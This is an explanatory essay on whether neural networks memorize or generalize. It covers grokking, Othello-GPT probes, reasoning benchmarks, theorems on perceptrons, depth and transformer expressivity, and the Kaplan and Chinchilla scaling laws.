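Researchers can learn more by testing a network on examples they kept out of its training. Power, Burda and colleagues did this in *Grokking* (2022) with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their small transformers had to fill in the missing entries of a table. They received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5.

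Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million. They called this late improvement "grokking". Early in training the network was in effect a lookup table, but by the end it could answer entries it had not been trained on. They added no nodes or data during training, so of the four meanings of "bigger", only longer training applies.

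Data and training time could partly replace each other. On a task about combining permutations, when the network had seen 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the training time needed to generalize by 40% to 50%. At 45% per point, removing five points would require about six times as much training. The networks did not generalize on every task. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they failed to do so within the time allowed, even when they had seen 95% of the table. They had memorized their examples, and their training scores were as good as those of networks that had found a rule.

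### An addition method that nobody programmed

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does after it generalizes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and then traced the calculation through its weights. The network does addition by rotation:

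1. It turns each number into an angle on a circle. For a whole number *k*, the number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles of the two numbers by multiplying sines and cosines, using the school identity cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb* and its partner for the sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This equals 1 when *c* is correct and is smaller otherwise.
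4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. For *c* = 17, all five cosines are 1 and the total is 5. For *c* = 18, they are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the total is about −1.97. With *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, so the two would be hard to tell apart. The network doesn't weight the five cosines exactly equally, but the principle is the same.

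Nanda and colleagues tested their account by deleting parts of the calculation. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the components for the five values of *k*, but the network did slightly better than before when they removed everything else, because some of what they deleted was left over from memorizing.

The researchers also tracked how the rotation method developed during training. The network memorized for the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation method gradually formed, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only when the memorized answers faded, from about pass 9,400 to 14,000. The sudden improvement therefore came from a gradual change inside the network.

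The network had room to store every training answer. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits, so the 3,831 training answers take about 26,000 bits. The network had over 220,000 parameters, which could hold that several times over even at 0.8 bits each. It lost its stored answers because of weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. This makes solutions that need large weights harder to maintain, and the rotation method solves the task with smaller weights than the stored answers need. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks in this study never generalized. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay, over a much longer run, so weight decay is probably not the only possible cause.

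Addition modulo 113 is a tiny task with a simple rule. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. They explain these results by the overall size of the weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned different ways of adding. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network, and they point out that larger models use more circuits on harder tasks.

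### A game board that nobody described

Othello is harder. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The moves were given as 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square where a player can move, with no description of the board.

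After training, the top choice of Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games with that opening was only 0.02%.

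The researchers then looked for the board inside the network. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to read the state of each square from the activity of the network's nodes. At the best layer, the probe misread about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for a probe trained on an untrained network. A probe can pick up information that a network doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the internal activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

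A simpler, linear probe had failed, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. Li and colleagues had labelled the discs black or white, but the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe works with those labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models also learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with guesses about the board that could be made without working out which discs had changed colour. The claim that networks learn the board held up best when the probes used the labels "mine" and "yours".

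This is good evidence that the network doesn't store a table of games, but it doesn't show that the network learned the rules as a person would. Researchers who examined its individual nodes in 2024 found one that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The node doesn't do this for similar lines elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, but later layers then correct it. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT combines a large number of local rules like this one. These rules take up much less space than a table of games but are much clumsier than the rulebook.

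The network also tracks the board only as accurately as its task requires. Two different boards can allow the same next moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a model trained on Othello and then retrained to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board usually allowed the same next moves as the real one. In the same paper, Othello models made little use of the board when given new tasks that depended on it, such as judging which colour had more discs. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this to training, which directly rewards only features that help predict the next move. A network learns other facts about the board indirectly, for example because they help with later moves.

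In a starker example from the 2025 study, researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sets of planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The best formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas did not include distance. When a comparison model was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, its answers implied the correct law every time. The orbit model may contain more physics than this extra training could bring out, but it had no readily reusable law of gravity. Similarly, Kepler could predict orbits before Newton explained them.

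### When the wording changes

Researchers cannot check a large language model against a complete set of rules, so they alter familiar problems and see whether its scores change. If a model has learned how to solve a problem, changing the names and numbers should make no difference.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned problems from a popular set of school mathematics questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models' scores varied from version to version and tended to fall when the numbers changed. They fell much further when a problem included an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis, presumably because such problems usually require using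 every number.

Part of the fall may come from contamination, meaning that the test questions, or close copies, were in the training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new problems to match the same school test. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, and the models most likely to reproduce the original questions tended to have the largest gaps. The strongest models of the time showed little difference. Contamination inflates scores, but it was not the main reason the best models did well.

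Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used puzzles of increasing difficulty to test models that write out long chains of thought. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles but failed on larger ones, even when the prompt contained the method. The researchers took this as a sign that the models did not reason in a general way.

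In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen argued that some answers were too long for the models to write and some puzzles had no solution. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. At roughly ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, writing them all out takes over 300,000 tokens, several times the 64,000 the models were allowed. In the river-crossing puzzles, a three-seat boat cannot take six or more pairs across, yet models lost marks for failing to do it. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that solved the 15-disk tower.

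The objection about impossible puzzles settles the cases it covers. The objection about length only partly succeeds, because some models already failed at ten disks, which take 1,023 moves and about 10,000 pieces of text. The program isn't conclusive either, because programming textbooks have printed the Tower of Hanoi solution for decades and a model could have memorized it. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, so the test may measure stamina more than understanding.

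These results come from 2024 and 2025 models that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Better evidence about the newest models comes from problems with no earlier version to memorize, such as the theorems first proved in 2026 and ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzles. A model that can solve such problems may still rely on a remembered pattern when a question looks familiar.

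### What tips the balance

The same network can store some things and generalize about others, and the amount of data relative to its capacity strongly affects the mix. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, models memorized passages until they reached capacity. With more data than they could hold, they memorized less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. One theory is that a full network has to save space by using what passages have in common. Around the point where the data just filled the network, its performance on new text got worse before it improved, a pattern known as double descent.

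A correct quotation is therefore weak evidence of storage. Morris and colleagues gave models the first half of a passage and asked for the rest. With enough training data, the models completed passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen. (The researchers had removed duplicates. A famous poem appears in ordinary training text many times, and a model has much more reason to store it.)

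Memorization rose with the number of parameters and fell with the amount of data. The sceptical argument's third premise, that a larger network just holds more of the same, is therefore most plausible when developers add nodes without adding data, because the network then has more room to store its examples. Developers of large models usually add data too. According to Morris and colleagues, current language models train on at least 100 pieces of text per parameter. Separately, larger networks can learn tasks too rare for smaller ones to pick up.

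The addition network had more than enough capacity to memorize its examples but still found a rule, so capacity is not the only influence on whether a network memorizes or generalizes. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed to generalize, compared with most other training settings. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough examples the delay disappeared, and accuracy on seen and unseen pairs rose together.

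Variety in the training data probably matters too. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones, and 5.17% of its top-ranked moves were illegal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes a test that forced games to take detours, in which the network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly and the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games cover only a narrow range of positions, but the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

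Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that extra nodes could help a network generalize. He proposes training networks with trillions of parameters on small, varied and carefully filtered data, changing the weights in very large steps. He expects such a network to perform badly for most of its training, memorize little, and then generalize much as people do. The proposal extends grokking to a scale at which nobody has demonstrated it, and Gwern rates his idea "unlikely" to be correct.

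## What does mathematics prove about adding nodes?

Small networks that learned clock arithmetic and Othello show what training produced in particular cases. Mathematicians can sometimes prove what every network of a given kind can or cannot do, however its developers train it. Their theorems deal with three questions that arguments about scaling often run together:

- Does any setting of the weights exist that would make a network of this size do the task?
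- Will training find that setting?
- How much can a network compute in one pass, meaning a single trip from its input through its layers to its output?

A network can have enough nodes for a task and still fail because training never reaches the right weights. A network with billions of nodes can also have too few layers to finish a long calculation in one pass.

### A task that one node cannot do

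A staircase light often has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. Logicians call this exclusive-or. Suppose a single node has to compute it from inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. The node outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold θ. Each of the four combinations of switch positions then imposes a condition on *w*₁, *w*₂ and θ.

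| Switches | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ. The last condition contradicts this, so no weights work, and the perceptron rule would never stop adjusting them.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this example in *Perceptrons* (1969), a book about the networks Rosenblatt had proposed. They also studied a larger version, parity, in which the output should be 1 when an odd number of the *n* inputs are on. In their networks a layer of feature nodes takes in parts of the input, and one output node weighs up the features. They proved that parity is impossible unless at least one feature node takes in all *n* inputs. The proof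 has four steps:

1. Parity depends only on how many inputs are on. Call this number *m*. If some weights solve the problem, one can average them over every reordering of the inputs and get a solution that treats all inputs alike.
2. After the averaging, the total reaching the output node is a polynomial in *m*. Its degree is at most the number of inputs that the best-connected feature node takes in.
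3. The total must be below the threshold for *m* = 0, above it for *m* = 1, below it for *m* = 2, and so on, so it has to cross the threshold *n* times.
4. A polynomial of degree *d* crosses a level at most *d* times, so *d* must be at least *n*.

A network with a million feature nodes, each taking in 99 of 100 inputs, therefore fails as surely as a network with ten.

### A hidden layer that solves parity

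If every hidden node may take in every input, *n* of them are enough. Hidden node *k* outputs 1 when at least *k* inputs are on. The weights from the hidden nodes to the output node alternate between +1 and −1. For three inputs, the network works like this:

| Inputs on | Node 1 (at least 1) | Node 2 (at least 2) | Node 3 (at least 3) | Node 1 − node 2 + node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
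| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output node fires when the total is above 0.5. With *n* = 2, the same design solves exclusive-or.

For 100 inputs, the network needs 100 hidden nodes and 100 × 100 + 100 = 10,100 weights. A table listing the answer for every combination of input values would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. So extra nodes can do more than store extra answers, which counts against the sceptic's third premise. But the nodes had to be connected in a suitable way before their number mattered.

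*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that the limits described in *Perceptrons* strictly applied only to single-layer perceptrons, though many readers thought the book had shown that neural networks were a dead end. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could escape many of these limits, but strongly doubted that anyone could train them. In a 1988 essay, reproduced as Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert wrote that the book had demonstrated "something much less" than the death of neural networks, and that calling one-layer perceptrons the heart of the approach was misleading.

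By 1988, backpropagation could train hidden layers, and a network had learned exclusive-or. That year Minsky and Papert published a new edition of their book, in which they asked whether successes on such small problems would carry over to large ones. The answer depends on how the number of nodes, the size of the weights and the training time grow with the problem.

One of the 1986 demonstrations of backpropagation shows why all three matter. A network with two hidden nodes learned to recognize whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical about its centre. The weights on each side of the centre were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible patterns on that side a different total. The same method works for 100 inputs with two hidden nodes, but the largest weight then has to be 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) times the smallest. The problem has become harder, but the number of hidden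 nodes doesn't reflect this.

### What universal approximation guarantees

Soon after, mathematicians settled whether one hidden layer is enough in principle. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the following for networks with an S-shaped activation function σ. Take any continuous function *f* whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any permitted error ε above zero. Then there are a number of hidden nodes *N* and a set of weights for which

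G(*x*) = α₁σ(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + α_Nσ(*w*_N·*x* + *b*_N)

differs from *f*(*x*) by less than ε at every point in that range. Each term is one hidden node, and α is its weight to the output. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently proved a similar result that also covers activation functions with a sudden jump.

Approximating a curve with a staircase shows why the result is plausible. Suppose a network has to approximate *x*² for *x* between 0 and 1, with an error of at most 0.05. Its output starts at 0.05, and nine hidden nodes each add 0.1, switching on at the points where *x*² reaches 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. An error of at most 0.005 takes 99 nodes, spaced more closely.

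The theorem does not guarantee that a large enough network will learn every task, and it leaves open how many nodes a task needs. With several inputs, the obvious way to extend the staircase is to divide the input range into a grid. Ten divisions per input make 1,000 cells for three inputs and ten billion for ten. Cleverer designs may need far fewer nodes, but Cybenko suspected that the great majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues left for later research how fast the number of hidden nodes must grow with the number of inputs.

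The theorem also doesn't cover training. Cybenko's proof assumes that networks cannot approximate some function and derives a contradiction, without ever constructing the weights. Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden nodes, or the lack of a fixed relationship between input and output. That is correct but not very reassuring, because "too few" includes cases where the task needs more nodes than anyone could build.

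Finally, the guarantee covers only inputs within the range. With an input of 2, all nine nodes of the staircase are on and the output is 0.95, but the correct answer is 4. The network has fitted the curve without learning the rule "multiply the number by itself", which a person could easily apply to 2.

Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network with *n* hidden nodes can fit any *n* separate examples exactly, whatever the answers are. A network with one hidden node per patient could reproduce every diagnosis in a hospital's records, including the wrong ones. Universal approximation is therefore compatible with the sceptic's view of a network as a store of examples. Simpler tools have the same property, since polynomials can also approximate any continuous function. But the universal approximation theorem does answer the objection that the basic form of neural networks restricts them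 to a narrow class of tasks, as the perceptron's did.

### Folding instead of adding

The number of nodes a task needs can depend heavily on how many layers they form. Telgarsky proved this in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) with a function shaped like a tent. It rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 as *x* goes to 1. Three nodes in two layers can compute it, using the common activation function that turns negative sums into zero.

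If the output goes through the same three-node block again, its graph has two tents side by side. An input of 0.3 becomes 0.6 after one pass, 0.8 after two and 0.4 after three. Each block folds the range in half like a sheet of paper, so the number of peaks doubles each time.

In a network with one input and a single hidden layer, each hidden node with this activation function adds at most one bend to the graph.

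| Blocks | Peaks | Nodes in the deep network | Hidden nodes needed in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 512 | 30 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 60 | 1,048,575 |

The last column is for an exact match, but Telgarsky proved that a shallow network can need exponentially many nodes even for a good approximation. For any whole number *k*, there is a function that a network with 2*k*³ + 8 layers and 3*k*³ + 12 nodes computes exactly, while every network with at most *k* layers and 2ᵏ nodes misses it by at least 1/64 on average. For *k* = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 nodes in some 16,000 layers, and no network with a million nodes in 20 layers can bring the average error below 1/64.

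The proof uses a limit on how many times a network's output can swing above and below a given level. For a network with *m* nodes in *l* layers, that limit is about 2(2*m*/*l*)ˡ. It is 20,000 for a hundred nodes in two layers and about 205 million for the same hundred in five layers. The number of layers is in the exponent and the number of nodes is in the base, so adding layers raises the limit much faster than adding nodes to the same layers.

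Telgarsky's tent function has a single input. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a similar gap for functions of many inputs, according to the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026). A network with two hidden layers can express their functions with a moderate number of nodes, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs a number of nodes that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

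These functions were designed to make the point, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the value of Telgarsky's theorem conceptual. Telgarsky also proved that depth has limits: if enough points are given random yes-or-no labels, any network of a given size, deep or shallow, will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong. Layers save nodes only when the task has a structure that repeated steps can exploit. Many real tasks plausibly do, since sentences contain phrases and long calculations contain short ones, but Telgarsky left open which functions need depth. His theorem also covers only what weights can represent, and training may not find the folding solution.

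### What a transformer can do in one pass

A trained language model has a large but fixed number of layers. It produces each word or part of a word in one pass through them, whether its input is a line or a whole book. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) asked what such a model can compute as its input grows.

Merrill and Sabharwal compared the transformer with a threshold circuit, which is built from threshold gates. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number, much like the hidden nodes in the parity network. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of the numbers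 inside it grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

Parity is in TC⁰, because one layer of *n* threshold gates and an output gate solve it. Some problems that require one step after another are probably not in TC⁰. One is finding the final position of a regular twenty-sided solid after *n* turns, each chosen from the 60 rotations that fit it back into the same space. If the object were a dial with 60 positions, one could add up all the turns at once, in any order, and take the remainder after dividing by 60. For the solid, the order matters so much that no fixed number of rounds of counting seems to be enough.

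More nodes in each layer would not change this, because TC⁰ already allows the number of gates to grow as any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. A network with a separate node for each possible list of *n* turns could do the task in a few layers, but it would need 60ⁿ of those nodes, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ten turns.

More layers help. Any two consecutive turns equal a single turn, so a network can combine the turns in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 128 turns and 20 for a million. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can do this kind of task if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. They also reported that the depth required in theory is close to the depth needed for successful training.

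The one-pass limit assumes that the problem of the turning solid lies outside TC⁰, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The limit applies only when inputs are long enough, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a real transformer might solve short cases easily. It also applies only to perfect solutions, and a model that is right 99% of the time may be good enough.

Transformers train quickly on huge amounts of text because they process all the pieces of a passage in parallel, but this parallelism also limits what they can compute. "The Parallelism Tradeoff" speculates that any design that can be trained at the same scale will have a similar weakness. It also mentions the opposite possibility, that the restriction helps learning by ruling out bad solutions, but gives no evidence for it.

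### How written steps extend the limit

A model that writes a chain of thought runs its layers again for every token, and each pass can use what earlier passes wrote. Reusing the same nodes in effect makes the network deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what the model can compute. The table gives step counts for an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

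| Growth in steps with input length *n* | Steps for *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | At most slightly more |
| Linear | 1,000 | Follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the turning solid |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
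| Any fixed power of *n* | varies | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the set of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. The proof assumes an idealized form of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text) and a slight change to how the network rescales its internal numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

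For short inputs, a developer may be able to choose between adding layers and having the network write out more steps. For long inputs that need many steps in sequence, writing out the steps can solve tasks that adding nodes probably cannot at any realistic network size. The sceptic is right that nodes alone are not enough for these tasks, but writing out steps reuses the learned weights and needs no new source of knowledge.

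### Testing the theory on trained models

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the theory to make a prediction about existing models. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit with a fixed number of layers can reach on it. They proved that if a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as meaningless filler, the model's accuracy cannot stay above the ceiling, however it was trained. For long lists of turns of the 60-position solid, the ceiling is about 1/60, the same as guessing. That figure depends on the unproved belief that the problem is outside TC⁰. If the problem is in TC⁰, the ceiling is 1.

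He and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on this task. Models that wrote down the position after every turn were right every time, for lists of up to 128 turns. Replacing the written positions with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what random guessing would give (1/60, or 1.7%).

They also trained models to answer without written steps, and checked how many turns a model could follow in one pass. Every model had a limit, which rose from about 8 turns with two layers to about 30 with four and 110 with eight. Longer lists did not raise a model's limit.

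The same experiments show that training can fail to find a solution the network could represent. He and colleagues tried a different set of 60 operations in which order also matters, but which a circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute. At 128 operations, models that did not write out their steps were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and were guessing the rest.

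Larger models gave a similar result when they got the task in words. He and colleagues told Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters where the object started and what each turn did. Without a chain of thought, none scored above 3%, even for four turns. The large models had not learned to follow the turns in one pass. The theorem cannot explain this failure, because it concerns long lists, and the small two-layer network could follow eight turns in one pass.

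He and colleagues removed the reasoning chains of four models, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, on ordinary mathematics problems, where the limit is unknown. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Larger models solved more problems without a chain, up to 33% for the largest, but the share that depended on the chain stayed roughly the same. The models had been trained to reason before answering, so part of the fall may come from making them answer in an unfamiliar way.

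Putting each chain's sentences in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the whole chain. These results fit the theory, in which the sequential work happens while the model writes the chain and the final pass only reads off the result. They don't show that every sentence in the chain was necessary.

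A chain of thought makes a solution possible but does not ensure that a model will find it. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tracked the object correctly in 62% of cases with four turns and 29% with eight. For longer lists, no Qwen3 model scored above 7.5%. The four-layer networks were perfect at 128 turns, but their job was much easier because they had trained on nothing else and the turns always had the same meaning. The large models had to look up each turn in the prompt, but they had far more nodes than the task requires.

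## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

The theorems about parity and depth establish what networks of a given size can compute, but not how well a particular large network will do after training. Developers want to know this in advance, because they can rarely afford to repeat a large training run. They estimate it with scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many smaller runs. The most widely used formula is

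L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

- L₀ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since a writer could have continued most sentences in several ways.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

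Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to over 400 models at DeepMind. They got L₀ = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The exponents α and β determine how many more parameters and how much more text each improvement requires. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that halving a term takes 2^(1/exponent) times as much of its resource. With Hoffmann's exponents, halving the second term takes about 7.7 times the parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times the text.

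### The first laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had earlier trained transformers at OpenAI with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text, between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers varied the size, the text and the network's shape, and measured the loss on text they had held back. When they plotted loss against size with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell on a straight line, which is the sign of a power law. With ample text, the loss was

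L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

A network with a hundred times as many parameters therefore has 100^(−0.076) = 0.70 times the loss, a cut of about 30%. Going from 1.5 billion to 150 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss from 2.30 to 1.62 and the perplexity from about ten to about five. A transformer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a hundredfold increase takes about ten times as many nodes in each layer. Another 30% cut would take another hundredfold increase in parameters.

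The number of layers had little effect on loss. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is consistent with the theorems about depth. Those theorems concern particular tasks, and an average over ordinary text can hide a failure on long sequential calculations.

Kaplan's law has no L₀, so it predicts that the loss will eventually fall to zero, which is impossible. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to level off. They also found that two of their formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a loss of about 1.7, though they thought these figures could be off by a factor of ten.

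Under Hoffmann's formula, the same hundredfold increase in parameters, with ample training text, lowers the loss only from 2.00 to 1.75, or 12%. The two exponents aren't directly comparable, because Kaplan's 0.076 applies to the whole loss and Hoffmann's 0.34 applies only to the part that more parameters can remove. The losses aren't strictly comparable either, because the two teams trained their models on different text.

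### How Chinchilla changed the advice

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommended spending most of any increase in computation on the network. Hoffmann interpreted their results to mean that a developer with ten times the computation should use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Several developers then built networks with between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

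Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to how that team had measured short training runs. Training usually changes the weights in smaller steps as it proceeds, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule of step sizes for every run. The loss measured partway through, while the steps were still large, was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there.

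Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing two DeepMind models that took about the same computation to train, the existing Gopher and the new Chinchilla. The table shows the results of applying their fitted formula to both models and to OpenAI's GPT-3, with the terms rounded.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
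| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Doubling Gopher's parameters would lower its predicted loss by 0.01, while doubling its training text would lower it by 0.04. Even with infinitely many parameters, Gopher's predicted loss would be 1.94, no better than that of a network a quarter of its size trained on more text. This is a good argument for the sceptic, because adding nodes barely lowers the predicted loss once a network has far too many parameters for the amount of text it trained on.

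The test results also favored Chinchilla, which averaged 67.6% on multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 25% for guessing. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had only these two large-scale runs.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of using the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller network on much more text, because a smaller network is cheaper to run.

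### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, between the two studies, and persuaded many researchers that size mattered more than they had thought. It had 175 billion parameters, while its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Before GPT-3, developers usually retrained a language model for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could put a few worked examples in the prompt and ask about a new case, without changing any weights. Researchers call this few-shot learning.

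GPT-3 answered 14.6% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly without examples and 29.9% with 64 examples. On TriviaQA, its score rose from 64.3% to 71.2%. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they could hardly have supplied the missing facts. They probably showed the model what sort of answer to give, which fits the sceptic's view of the model as a large store of information that the user has learned to search. But some other tasks, such as using a made-up word in a sentence after reading its definition, required information that was only in the prompt.

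GPT-3 trained on much more text than GPT-2, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding parameters. OpenAI's researchers got better evidence by training eight versions of GPT-3, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. Larger versions generally gained more from examples in the prompt.

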